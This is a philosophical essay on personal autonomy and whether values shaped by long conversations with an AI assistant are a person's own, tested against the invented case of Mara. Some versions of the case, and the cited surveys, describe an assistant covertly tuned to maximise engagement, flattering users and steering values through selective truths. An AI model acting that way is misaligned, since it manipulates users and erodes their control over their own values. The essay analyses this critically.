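# Whether preferences formed under pervasive AI influence are a person's own

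## The question, the terms and a test case

Autonomy is the ability to govern one's own life, and philosophers usually take it to require that a person act on desires and values that are her own. They disagree widely about what makes them her own, because nobody forms her values from nothing. Parents, schools, friends, books and advertisers all influence them, and now conversational AI systems do too. People ask these systems whether to leave a job, how to answer a difficult parent and what is worth wanting, and some come away with aims they did not have before. The question is whether those aims are their own. It is much harder to answer when the same conversations have also shaped how they judge their aims.

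### Why the question arises now

In February 2026, 24 per cent of American adults said they used AI chatbots every day (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the same survey of 5,119 adults, found that the most common uses were searching for information and getting help with work. One adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support.

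A sizeable minority of people now bring AI their personal questions, which are the ones that bear on what they want. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers the 27 per cent of American adult internet users who had used a language model for at least one personal purpose in the previous six months. Using one for amusement was enough to count, but 53 per cent of this group still agreed that they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 59 per cent called it very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions. Other surveys suggest that AI supplements human advisers more often than it replaces them. According to HealthDay's *More Americans Accepting Stress As An Unavoidable Part Of Daily Life* (2026), a report on the American Psychological Association's yearly survey, about half of those who use AI had talked with a chatbot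 as they would with a friend, but only one in ten relied on it for advice more than on friends and family.

Tools have always changed how people get what they want, as a route planner does when it finds the way to a chosen destination. A conversation with an AI can also change what they want. Someone may begin a conversation about moving to another city wanting to go and end it wanting to stay, and experiments show that AI tools can shift people's opinions. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes several ways in which AI could distort what people believe and want. A system can manipulate a person by detecting and exploiting weaknesses in her decision-making, often covertly. It can narrow the options she sees until her preferences adjust to fit them, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. It can also mislead her or surround her with poor information.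 Prunkl's examples come mainly from recommendation systems, the software that picks what a search engine or social network displays. An assistant that someone talks to every day could have all of these effects, and it can also argue, console and teach.

Some AI products now act without being asked. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", AI agents that run all the time, monitor a user's connected email and calendar, and flag changes the user may have missed. What such an agent flags each day may well affect what its user comes to care about.

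### Autonomy, competence and authenticity

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, John Christman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003, revised 2025), describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. Christman sorts the conditions philosophers set for autonomy into two groups.

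Competence means having the reasoning, self-control and imagination that self-government requires, and being free enough from illness and self-deception to use them. Authenticity means that the desires and values a person acts on are her own. A person can have one without the other. A man confused by a high fever may keep all his values but be temporarily unable to govern himself. A recruit brainwashed by a cult may plan with great skill, but only for goals the cult gave him.

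Prunkl divides the subject a little differently, into authenticity and agency. Agency in this sense means being able to act on one's values, which includes having meaningful options. Competence concerns only a person's abilities, so someone with few options can still be highly competent.

Autonomy also differs from freedom in the everyday sense. A person is free in that sense if nothing stops her from doing what she wants and she has the means to do it, whereas autonomy depends on how she came to want it. A manipulator who has shaped her desires can leave her free to pursue them, because he wants her to act on them, but she still lacks autonomy.

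A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one particular respect. Christman's example is the addicted smoker, who runs the rest of her life well. So someone can ask whether a friend's new ambition is really hers without implying that the friend can't run her own life.

Christman also distinguishes basic autonomy, the ordinary status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, a condition of complete authenticity that few people or none may reach. Any sensible account of basic autonomy has to grant it to most adults. Outside influence, including influence from AI, therefore cannot be enough by itself to make a value inauthentic, because then no adult would have authentic values.

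Some influences undermine self-government and others merely contribute to it. *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that every account of autonomy tries to distinguish the two. Philosophers agree on the standard examples of undermining influence, above all brainwashing and addiction, but not on why these undermine self-government. Without an explanation, there is no reliable way to judge a new kind of influence that resembles brainwashing in some respects and a good education in others.

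A few more terms help avoid begging the question. A *cultivated preference* is one that an AI system helped to form, whether or not anyone intended it. The term leaves open whether the preference is authentic. An *implanted value* is one that came from outside and is not the person's own, so calling a value implanted requires an argument. *Endorsement* means approving, on reflection, of having a desire and of being moved by it. A person's *standards of judgement* are the values and habits of reasoning she uses to assess her other preferences.

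### Good for her, wrong done to her, or her own?

Arguments about AI influence often fail to separate three questions: whether the new preference is good for the person, whether someone wronged her in bringing it about, and whether it is her own. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Suppose a wife slips a tasteless drug into her husband's coffee, and it removes his craving for drink. His health improves, but she has wronged him, and it is doubtful at best that his new indifference to whisky is his own. Now suppose a friend secretly reads a man's diary, learns what moves him, and gives him a novel that he comes to love. The friend has also wronged him, but it would be odd to say that his love of the novel isn't his own. A woman who thinks hard about the dangers of climbing alone without ropes, and then takes it up, has a preference that may well be bad for her but is surely her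 own. A man who has been terrified of dogs since one bit him in childhood may regard the fear as alien to him, although nobody wronged him.

The last of these matters for AI in particular. The fear of dogs shows that a process with no author can also leave a person with attitudes that are not hers. People tend to look for a culprit when they suspect that a desire is not really someone's own, and they tend to drop the suspicion, mistakenly, when they find none.

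Whether a preference is a person's own has practical consequences. Christman points out that autonomy is tied to people's standing as responsible agents, their claim to an equal political voice and their protection from paternalism (interference for their own good). If a woman's preference is her own, her family may tell her it is foolish, but they should leave the decision to her. If it is not, they have a reason to look further, but that alone does not entitle them to overrule her, since a person may have a right to be left alone with a desire that a manipulator gave her.

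### The case of Mara

An invented case can test the rival accounts. At 25, Mara wants a demanding life in music, with its practice, travel and rejection. She starts using an AI assistant and talks with it regularly for ten years. At 35, she prefers a quiet life in the assistant's company. She has thought about the change and endorses it. She is glad to have this preference and to live by it.

Throughout, the assistant told Mara only truths, used no drug or implant, and taught her how to weigh reasons. Each of these facts rules out an easy verdict. Because the assistant gave her no false beliefs, nobody can say that she would drop the preference once she learned the facts about music or quiet lives, although the assistant still chose which truths to mention and when. Because nothing acted directly on her brain, the change came through talk, as most changes of heart do. And because the assistant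 taught her to reason, she may well be more competent at 35 than she was at 25. For example, it might have taught her to ask how much of any ambition is a wish for other people's applause, which is a fair question that a wise relative might also ask.

The case comes in four versions.

In version A, the company that operates the assistant secretly tuned it to increase the hours people spend talking to it. The company had no opinion about music, but a woman who spends her evenings at home talks to the assistant more than one who spends them in rehearsal.

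In version B, nobody intended the change. It came about because each high rating Mara gave made the assistant more likely to give similar answers. On tired evenings she gave high ratings to answers that made rest sound reasonable, so she received more of them. These answers gradually changed what seemed reasonable to her, which changed her later ratings. Her own approval steered every step of the process, but neither she nor anyone else chose where it was going.

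In version C, Mara asked at the start to be changed in this way, perhaps because her ambition was making her miserable. The 25-year-old who loved music herself requested the change, which gives the outcome a kind of authority it lacks in A and B. How much authority depends on how well she understood what she was asking for.

In version D, a human mentor, not an AI, held the same conversations with Mara, word for word, and she now prefers the mentor's company. Many people who find version B disturbing will find this one touching, or at least ordinary. If they are right to react differently, the reason must lie in who or what was speaking, or in something about the relationship, since Mara heard the same words in both versions.

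Mara would find it hard to tell versions A and B apart. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35 per cent of people who use AI for personal purposes said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27 per cent said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. These impressions fit either version, because a system that a company built to hold attention and one that drifted towards whatever its user liked would both flatter the user.

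Mara's state of mind at 35 can be exactly the same in all four versions, including her beliefs, her contentment and the reasons she would give a friend. An account based only on what she now thinks and wants must therefore treat all four alike. Anyone who condemns A but accepts D has to appeal to something outside her present state of mind.

### The judge is part of what changed

Suppose an old friend tells Mara that the assistant has talked her out of her life. She spends a weekend away from the assistant, writes down the case for music and the case for the life she has, compares them, and concludes that she was right to change. In comparing them, she asks how much of each ambition is a wish for applause. Music does badly by that measure, and quiet evenings do well. Her review is honest and competent, but she learned this standard from the assistant, so the standard is itself part of the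 change she is trying to assess.

Buss and Westlund explain the source of this problem with a political comparison. When an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, an observer can tell the two apart and see who is giving the orders. A single person does not contain two independent parties like these, because the one who governs is also the one who is governed. They also mention a case that looks easier, in which an education takes away a person's ability to question her own attitudes, which would leave her governed by her "programmers". Mara can still question her attitudes, and does so rather well, using methods the assistant supplied.

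The natural way to check a suspect preference is to ask the person to reflect on it. Prunkl, drawing on Christman's work, recommends something close to this for AI systems, saying that researchers should not only watch what users do but also find out whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect critically. This would catch much ordinary manipulation, the kind people resent as soon as they notice it. Mara passes this test, but Christman himself records the worry that a manipulated person's reflective judgements may be as tainted as the desires she is reflecting on. If that is true of Mara, an observer can learn very little from her passing.

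People's reports about themselves have the same limit. In the Elon University survey, 74 per cent of those who use AI for personal purposes agreed that they are true to themselves when they interact with it. They may be right, but Mara would also agree in every version of her case that includes an AI. One in five of the same group said they had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. This is a small, real instance of Mara's predicament, because they were relying on AI to help judge its own influence on them.

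Mara at 25 and her old friend could also judge whether her preference for a quiet life is her own. Her younger self would presumably have been appalled by it. But her family, a teacher and a world of young musicians who admired sacrifice had shaped her standards then too, and if an earlier self always had a veto, nobody could properly outgrow anything. The friend has escaped the assistant's influence, but he has values of his own, and he is better placed to say whether the quiet life is good for her than whether it is hers. She could accept that it is not good for her and still ask him why that should make it any less hers.

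## Preferences as one's own because one endorses them

Mara's obvious reply to her friend is that the quiet life is hers because she wants it and, having thought about it, is glad to want it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this kind of reply in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* and revised it over the next three decades. Philosophers call the theory hierarchical because it sorts a person's desires into levels and uses the higher levels to judge the lower ones.

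### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette or a career in music. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire, as when a smoker wishes she did not crave cigarettes. People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

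Frankfurt gave the word "will" a narrow meaning to mark this difference. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing her action. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. The doctor wants to have the craving, but he has no second-order volition in its favour because he does not want it to be his will.

Frankfurt thought that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He called the others wantons and gave small children as an example. A wanton may be clever about getting what it wants, as Whittingham points out in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

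Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that the wish to abstain should determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is in his own head. The willing addict likes being addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His craving is his own because he endorses it, even though the drug produced the craving in both men.

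Frankfurt's 1971 account implies that the willing addict's will is not free. It locates freedom of the will in bringing one's will into line with one's second-order volitions, but the addict's craving would win whether or not he approved of it. Frankfurt added, in a sentence that the online notes *Frankfurt's Theory* quote, that people can feel the lack of this freedom when they realise that the match is "only a happy chance". As the philosopher Greenspan notes, Frankfurt did not make free will a condition of moral responsibility, so he could still hold the addict responsible for taking the drug.

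Frankfurt later seems to have dropped the requirement that a person herself bring about the match between the desire that moves her and the one she wants to be moved by. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) says that a person's will is free when these desires match, with no conflict at any level. On this view, she would be free even if the harmony came from chance or from causes outside her control.

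Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted. She need not be enthusiastic or even especially thoughtful. Most people accept most of their desires without noticing, and Frankfurt says they can do so "in weary resignation". A desire stops being a person's own when she rejects it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill a son he adores. He has the desire, but he doesn't really want to kill his son, and he denies that the desire gives him even a weak reason to do it. A rejected desire may still overpower a person, as a tyrant might, but it has no authority over her.

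### Independence, values and plans

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view in the 1970s, saw that someone else might have produced a person's endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he held in 1976 that a man who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". Dworkin called the missing element procedural independence. It depends on how a person comes to endorse something, not on what she endorses, so a soldier who chose a life of obedience can have it.

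This condition deals with manipulation directly, but it needs an account of which influences are decisive in the wrong way. Dworkin suggested separating influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Mara's assistant improved her critical faculties, and in doing so gave her the standard by which music did badly. By 1988 Dworkin no longer required that a person actually identify with her motives. He required instead that she be able to change her preferences in light of uncompelled reflection and to act on them.

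In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected to using any desire to determine which desires are a person's own. A desire about another desire is still a desire, and he saw no reason why being about another desire should give it special authority. He appealed to values instead. Whittingham explains that Watson distinguished a person's valuational system, her long-term ends and principles, from her motivational system, the desires that actually move her, with their various strengths. She is unfree when the two conflict, for example when she chases short-term pleasures she does not care about and neglects the family she values.

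Michael Bratman's version relies on plans. Someone can be wholehearted for an evening about something that has no place in the rest of her life. As Buss and Westlund explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plans tie a person's earlier and later selves together, so they are good evidence of where she stands. If on one bad night a student wholeheartedly wants to drop out, but everything she has arranged depends on her finishing, her plans show where she stands better than her mood does.

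All these versions hold that a person fails to govern herself when she acts on a motive she rejects. Buss and Westlund note that the strict forms of these views also agree that it does not matter where her higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are well informed.

### The case for endorsement

Frankfurt defended ignoring where someone's attitudes came from. He argued that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, which they do when they identify with some of their dispositions, whoever or whatever caused them. He disagreed with Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for their characters because their own voluntary acts helped to form them.

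His best support for this is the opposite case. Suppose a woman deliberately took up gambling, cultivated the habit, and now sincerely struggles against it. She is responsible for having started, but when the urge overpowers her, she acts against her will. Although her own choices caused the urge, it is not hers in the sense that matters. This makes it less surprising that a desire someone got from elsewhere can be her own.

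The example of the two addicts also supports his view. They can have the same chemistry, history and strength of craving. If only one of them is at odds with what he does, the difference must lie in their attitudes to the craving. An account based only on how the craving began would leave out this difference.

Frankfurt also thought that a person assessing her life has to begin with what she already cares about, because someone who suspends all her convictions has no basis left for deciding what to care about. Mara's friend may want her to judge the quiet life by standards that nobody gave her, but he has no such standards either.

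### A manipulator who supplies a whole character

Frankfurt accepted that people can be morally responsible for choices that result from manipulation. John Martin Fischer, who holds that a person's responsibility depends partly on the history behind her conduct, challenged him on this, and Frankfurt replied in *Contours of Agency*, a 2002 collection of essays on his work. He wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, and not merely a few new thoughts and feelings, she is morally responsible for the choices to which that character leads her. Circumstances beyond our control form all of us, he argued, and they can change a person radically without ending her responsibility. He thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's design.

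His reply was about responsibility, which is not quite the same as having values of one's own. The two are closely linked in the Stanford lectures, where a person takes responsibility for her attitudes by the same act that makes them hers.

Philosophers now call this a hard-line reply to manipulation arguments. On this view, the manipulator may still have done his victim a terrible wrong. The reply applies only if the character he gives her is coherent. If he plants one foreign desire in an otherwise unchanged woman, she will probably reject it, as Frankfurt rejected the murderous impulse he imagined, and then it is not hers. If he readjusts her from minute to minute, she will have no settled attitudes with which to endorse anything.

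On this account, however, more thorough manipulation can make a person's new desires count as her own. She can disown desires a manipulator gave her if she still has attitudes that resist them. If he changes those attitudes too, the desires count as hers because she no longer has any objection to them. Critics who cannot accept this usually add a condition about how she acquired her character.

### The regress and Frankfurt's replies

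Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman questioned whether the higher levels deserve their authority, since a person's reflection may be as tainted as the desires it judges. Friedman considered a woman brought up to accept a subordinate role. Her life accords with her highest principles, but she is frustrated and depressed in it. A hierarchical account treats the frustration as not truly her own, but Friedman thought it might be her only reliable guide.

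Suppose Mara sometimes hears a cello through a wall and has to leave the room. If she dismisses the feeling as a leftover from a vain youth, it is external to her on Frankfurt's account. But it may be the only part of her response to music that the assistant did not help form.

One objection to the endorsement view is that it leads to a regress. If a first-order desire is a person's own only because a second-order volition endorses it, then something must make that volition her own. A third-order volition could do so, but a fourth would then have to endorse the third, and so on. If the series stops, the highest attitude is hers without being endorsed, so it is unclear why the first-order desire needed endorsement.

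In 1971 Frankfurt said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to a desire. Watson called this arbitrary (quoted in Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", but he denied that the stopping point was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the total and gets the same answer could go on checking for ever, but she has no reason to, because she expects the answer to stay the same.

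In 1992 Frankfurt offered a simpler answer. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind in which she has no tendency to change how things stand, not a further attitude that would itself need approval.

These replies answer the regress if it is a problem about conflict. If a person's attitudes already agree, she needs no higher authority to settle a dispute among them, and satisfaction ends the series without adding another level. The replies do not answer Thalberg and Friedman. Repeating a sum catches slips, but not a faulty rule. A child who has learned to carry digits wrongly will get the same wrong total each time and be content with it. During her weekend away from the assistant, Mara checked her answer by a rule she had learned from it, so the agreement between her two answers is very weak evidence that the rule is right.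 Frankfurt could answer that sums have a correct total whatever anyone thinks, and that he denies anything comparable exists for what a person should care about. That removes the idea of a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the standard Mara got from the assistant should have more authority over her than the feeling she gets from the cello.

Peeters argues that satisfaction conflicts with Frankfurt's idea of persons as active, since someone can be satisfied without doing anything. An exhausted woman, for example, may have no inclination to change her condition because she lacks the energy to want anything different. In version B, Mara gave the ratings that steered the assistant on evenings when she was tired, so part of what now looks like her consent may have come from fatigue.

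Even the idea of identifying with a desire is ambiguous. Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that identifying with a trait may mean only admitting that one has it, as any addict can, or it may mean approving of it. Requiring approval excludes too much, since a man's quick temper can be thoroughly his own although he wishes he were calmer. David Velleman, whose argument Peeters takes up, thinks that disowning a motive can be self-deception. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Velleman's reading, the Rat Man's effort to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill.

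### Mara in all four versions

At 35, Mara wants to spend her evenings with the assistant, wants that desire to move her, and has no inclination to change. So on Frankfurt's account, the preference is hers in cases A, B, C and D. Watson's and Bratman's versions give the same result, because her values and plans changed along with her desires. Only Dworkin's 1976 version could separate the four cases, and only by looking at how her endorsement came about.

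Even her request in version C does not make the preference any more her own, because it is only part of how she came to have it. If she had come to loathe the quiet life, having asked for it would not make it hers now, just as the gambler's early enthusiasm does not make her present urges her own. The secret in version A matters only if she discovers it. If the discovery disgusted her and she began to fight her wish to talk to the assistant, the wish would stop being her own, but on Frankfurt's account the discovery would not show that it had never been hers. If she didn't mind and carried on, it would stay hers.

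Defenders of the account do not regard this as a defect, because they think the unease about versions A and B has other sources. The company in A wronged Mara, and she can be angry about that without giving up the life she has. The drift in B may have been bad for her, and her friend is free to tell her so. But to claim that the preference isn't hers, he would have to say which attitudes belong to the real Mara. The obvious candidates are the ones she had at 25, but other people had shaped those too. Defenders will also object that if he uses his verdict to override a competent woman who is at peace with her life, he is replacing her judgement with his own, as he accuses the assistant of doing.

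On Frankfurt's account, an implanted value is not a person's own if she resists it or would disown it as soon as she noticed it. The account does not exclude a value that was implanted along with the standards she uses to approve of it. Defenders reply that such a value is her own if she holds it wholeheartedly, wherever it came from. Thalberg and Friedman object that an influencer who shapes both the desire and the standard can arrange for her to hold it wholeheartedly.

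## Preferences as one's own because of how they were formed

If an influencer can get a person to endorse a value, that person's endorsement is weak evidence that the value is their own. On historical accounts, whether it is their own therefore depends on how they came to hold it. A watch looks the same whether its wearer bought it or stole it, but whether he owns it depends on how he got it. Likewise, on these accounts, two people can have identical values that are one person's own but not the other's.

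Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, gives a simple version. Like Thalberg and Friedman, he thinks that higher-order desires cannot guarantee autonomy, and he defines authentic values as those with a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. The definition handles brainwashing easily, but people who disagree about whether Mara's assistant manipulated her will also disagree about whether the quiet life is hers, and the definition gives them no way to settle it. John Christman and Alfred Mele worked out more detailed tests.

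### Christman's two versions

Christman published his first test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, he started from the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin and tried to solve their problems by bringing in the way a person acquired her beliefs and desires. On the 1991 test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

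1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The test is partly hypothetical because few people watch their own values form. A man may love fishing because his grandfather took him every summer. This preference passes the test because, although he never thought about how it formed, he would not have minded if he had. A woman may prefer to live alone because her sister, who wanted company in old age, spent years quietly finding fault with every man she met. This preference fails because she would have put a stop to what her sister was doing if she had noticed. The other two conditions rule out cases where people fail to resist only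 because they are under hypnosis or deceiving themselves.

Christman rewrote the test in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. The new version concerns the basic values and commitments that organise a person's life, and it has conditions for both competence and authenticity:

1. She has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills to form effective intentions to act on the value.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
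3. If she engaged in sustained critical reflection on the value, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of the history that produced it, she would not be alienated from it.
4. No reflection-distorting factor constrains the reflection that the third condition imagines.

A person is alienated from a value, in the sense used here, if she feels and judges that she cannot sustain it as part of an acceptable life story organised by her practical identity. Her practical identity is the set of central commitments through which she sees the world, deliberates and acts.

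The new wording changes the result in some cases. A boy who fought every piano lesson his mother imposed but now loves to play fails the 1991 test because he resisted the process. He passes the 2009 test if he can look back on those lessons without feeling that his love of the piano is foreign to him. The 2009 test also avoids the complaint that Frankfurt's account requires too much approval, because alienation is a stronger reaction than disapproval.

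Both versions rely on a person's ability to examine herself. Christman admits in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts of this kind appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The hypothetical wording eases the demand, since nobody has to carry out the review, but it also makes the result harder to know. It is easy to guess how the fisherman would react to the history of his hobby, but much harder to guess how someone would react to an accurate history of ten years of conversations.

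### Ann, Beth and the dean

Alfred Mele discussed Christman's first test in *History and Personal Autonomy* and developed an alternative in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. The book's best-known case concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and they conclude that it is how she ranks her values. Brainwashers then give Beth the same ranking and remove every value that competes with it.

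Neither woman knows any of this. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and decides that her old life must have become dull without her noticing. When she reflects, her values fully support her new way of living, just as Ann's support hers.

Frankfurt's account has to treat the two alike. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess a value and reject it. He does not say that all bypassing makes a value inauthentic. In his special sense of the word, a person is compelled to have a value if all of the following are true:

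- She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
- Because of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it.
- She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has no attitudes, and had none earlier, that would support her identifying with the value, apart from attitudes that are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she did not ask for.

The third clause exempts a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his taste for tobacco. The fourth exempts a lazy man who has always longed to be industrious, if the dean's brainwashers make him so. Beth now has plenty of attitudes that support her devotion to work, but the exception in the fourth clause excludes them because the brainwashers put them there.

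Unlike Mele's account, Christman's 2009 test depends on how Beth would react if she learned what the dean had done. Judging by Ann's ranking of values, she might say that he had done her a favour. Christman could reply that the brainwashing distorts her reflection, because it removed the values that would have led her to object. That seems right, but the verdict then depends entirely on his fourth condition, which needs an account of what counts as distortion.

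### Mara's ten years

The assistant gave Mara true reasons, and over ten years she weighed them and became better at weighing them. Nobody bypassed her capacities as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's, so on Mele's account she is not compelled to value the quiet life in version A, B, C or D. In version C she would not be compelled even if her capacities had been bypassed, because she asked for the change.

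Someone might extend the idea of bypassing to cover the choice of which truths to mention. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. One is to focus someone's attention on the part of an option that she fears and heighten the fear. Another is to make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. A speaker can do both without lying. If the assistant kept coming back to musicians who ended up poor and bitter, Mara may have weighed each story sensibly, but she could not weigh the stories she never heard. But every teacher and parent also selects what to mention, so a sense of "bypassing" that covers all selection would make nearly everyone's values inauthentic.

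A condition in Mele's wider theory seems more useful here. For readers who accept compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if everything they do has prior causes, he offers a set of conditions that are together sufficient for autonomy. One is that a person's beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about the matters that concern her. Mara fails this condition in both versions. In version A she does not know that the company tuned her adviser to keep her talking, and in version B she does not know that her own ratings were shaping its advice. But because the conditions are only sufficient, failing one does not prove that she lacks autonomy. Telling Mara the facts would also repair the failure at once, whereas nobody thinks that telling Beth about the dean would make Beth's new values her own.

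Version A does worse on Christman's 1991 test. If Mara had paid attention to what was happening at 26, she would have seen that her adviser's maker gained from every evening she stayed at home, and she might well have switched assistants or discounted what hers told her about rest. The test depends on whether she would have resisted the process, not whether she would have liked the result, so her younger self's dislike of a later preference would not be enough to fail it. A young musician might be appalled by the thought of a quiet life and still not object to the reading, arguing and thinking that eventually led her to want one.

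Version B might fail as well. If Mara had known that the high ratings she gave on tired evenings were teaching the assistant to speak well of rest, she might have stopped giving them. Fatigue also plausibly inhibits self-reflection, so the second condition applies to those evenings. Versions C and D would probably pass, since she asked for the change in C, and in D she would have found only a mentor saying what he thought. The 1991 test could therefore produce the verdicts many people are drawn to. Among the endorsement accounts, only Dworkin's early version could do the same.

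But the process took ten years, and the answer depends on when she attends to it. At 26 she would have judged it mostly by standards she had before she started using the assistant. At 33 she might have approved of it. If her early resistance settles the matter, the test again gives the wrong result for the boy who hated piano lessons. But if her later acceptance settles it, the assistant's influence passes the test as long as it lasts long enough to change her standards.

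The result of the 2009 test depends largely on what counts as an "adequate" description of Mara's history. She heard honest reasons for ten years, but they came from an assistant that a company had tuned to take up her time. She is more likely to feel alienated if she hears both facts, though she may not even then. She could say that publishers also want her money and that their novels may still be good. She could also ask how much of her unease is hurt pride, a kind of question the assistant taught her to ask.

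Whether the fourth condition disqualifies that answer depends on what counts as a distortion. If every habit of reasoning that came from someone else counts, nobody's reflection is undistorted, but if only habits that weaken reasoning count, Mara's reflection is fine. A more promising suggestion is that a habit distorts when a person applies it in only one direction. Mara asks how much of her ambition was a wish for applause. If she never asks how much of her love of quiet evenings is a fear of failure, her reflection is lopsided, although each step is sound. Christman's requirement that she reflect "over a variety of conditions" would help, because a season among working musicians might prompt the question that her weekend alone did not.

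### Duplicates and first values

Historical accounts imply that someone's past matters even if it has left no trace in her present state of mind. Critics test this by imagining people who have no past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. He was interested in whether the copy's words would mean anything, but the example also raises a question about autonomy. Michael McKenna later compared a woman who has lived an ordinary life with a duplicate, "Suzie Instant", whom a god creates as an adult with the same values and with false memories of the same life. If Suzie Instant can govern herself from her first day, a person doesn't need a history of forming her own values. If she can't, it is hard to say what she lacks, since she can reason, plan and criticise herself as well as her counterpart can.

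Mele replies that his condition is negative, requiring only that a person not have a certain kind of bad history. Beth had capacities that could be bypassed, but Suzie Instant had none before the god made her, so there was nothing to bypass.

This reply answers the objection but creates another difficulty. The god chose Suzie's values as completely as the dean chose Beth's, so Beth differs from Suzie in what she lost. That loss is an excellent reason to say that the dean wronged Beth, but it is less clearly a reason to say that her current values belong to someone else, or to no one. (Mele's later zygote argument, in which a goddess plans a man's life from conception, raises a related problem for compatibilists.) A defender of the historical view who accepts this reply should say that Mara's preference is suspect because of what the assistant displaced, and not merely because the assistant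 supplied it.

Children are a real-life case of a similar problem, which Robert Noggle called the paradox of self-creation in a 2005 essay. Suppose a value is a person's own only if she accepted it on the basis of values that were already her own. She must then have acquired those earlier values in the same way, and so on back to infancy. But an infant has no values with which to accept or reject anything, so her first values must have come from outside. They are therefore not her own, and neither is anything she later builds on them. On this reasoning, nobody has ever had a value of her own. Christman anticipated this problem in 1991, when he wrote that no one's will comes "blossoming out of nowhere".

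Noggle's solution is to exempt a person's first values. A self emerges gradually during childhood, and its first core commitments are authentic because they constitute that self, so there was no earlier self for them to be foreign to. Later values are authentic if they grow out of that self through its own operation. Mele's negative condition gives a similar result, because a toddler has few capacities to bypass. Christman's tests don't require anyone to have chosen her first values either, since they depend only on whether she resists or feels alienated.

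Mara already had a self when she met the assistant at 25, so the exemption does not cover her. But it would cover a child who learned her first standards from an AI. On Noggle's solution, those standards would be as much hers as standards she learned from her parents, whatever the company behind the AI intended. Some readers will reject the solution for this reason. The alternative is to explain why parents may supply a child's first values and a machine may not. That explanation would have to appeal to something other than the child's history of choosing, because she has none in either case.

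Noggle's idea of growth also makes slow influence hard to criticise. If each small change in Mara's outlook made sense to her given her outlook the month before, then the quiet life grew out of her earlier self, even though that self would not have recognised it.

### Shifts that nobody notices

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply the historical approach to AI systems that support people's decisions. They begin with an example from the philosopher Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses software to cut 250 applicants to a shortlist. Because such software is prone to bias, she may act against her own commitment to fairness. Endorsement accounts can explain what has gone wrong, because her action conflicts with her values. But Buijsman and colleagues call these accounts "static" and say they assume that she formed her values authentically. If years of reading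 the software's shortlists changed her idea of a good candidate, she would no longer feel any conflict.

They note that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change of values authentic, but propose one basic condition: the person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it supports or undermines her practical identity. Citing experiments in which people took on a system's slant, mostly without noticing, they suggest that such shifts could build up over time into values that conflict with a person's core commitments. They consider this harder to repair than a loss of skill, because a person may recover a skill once the AI is gone, whereas changed values are hard to detect and may resist attempts to reverse them.

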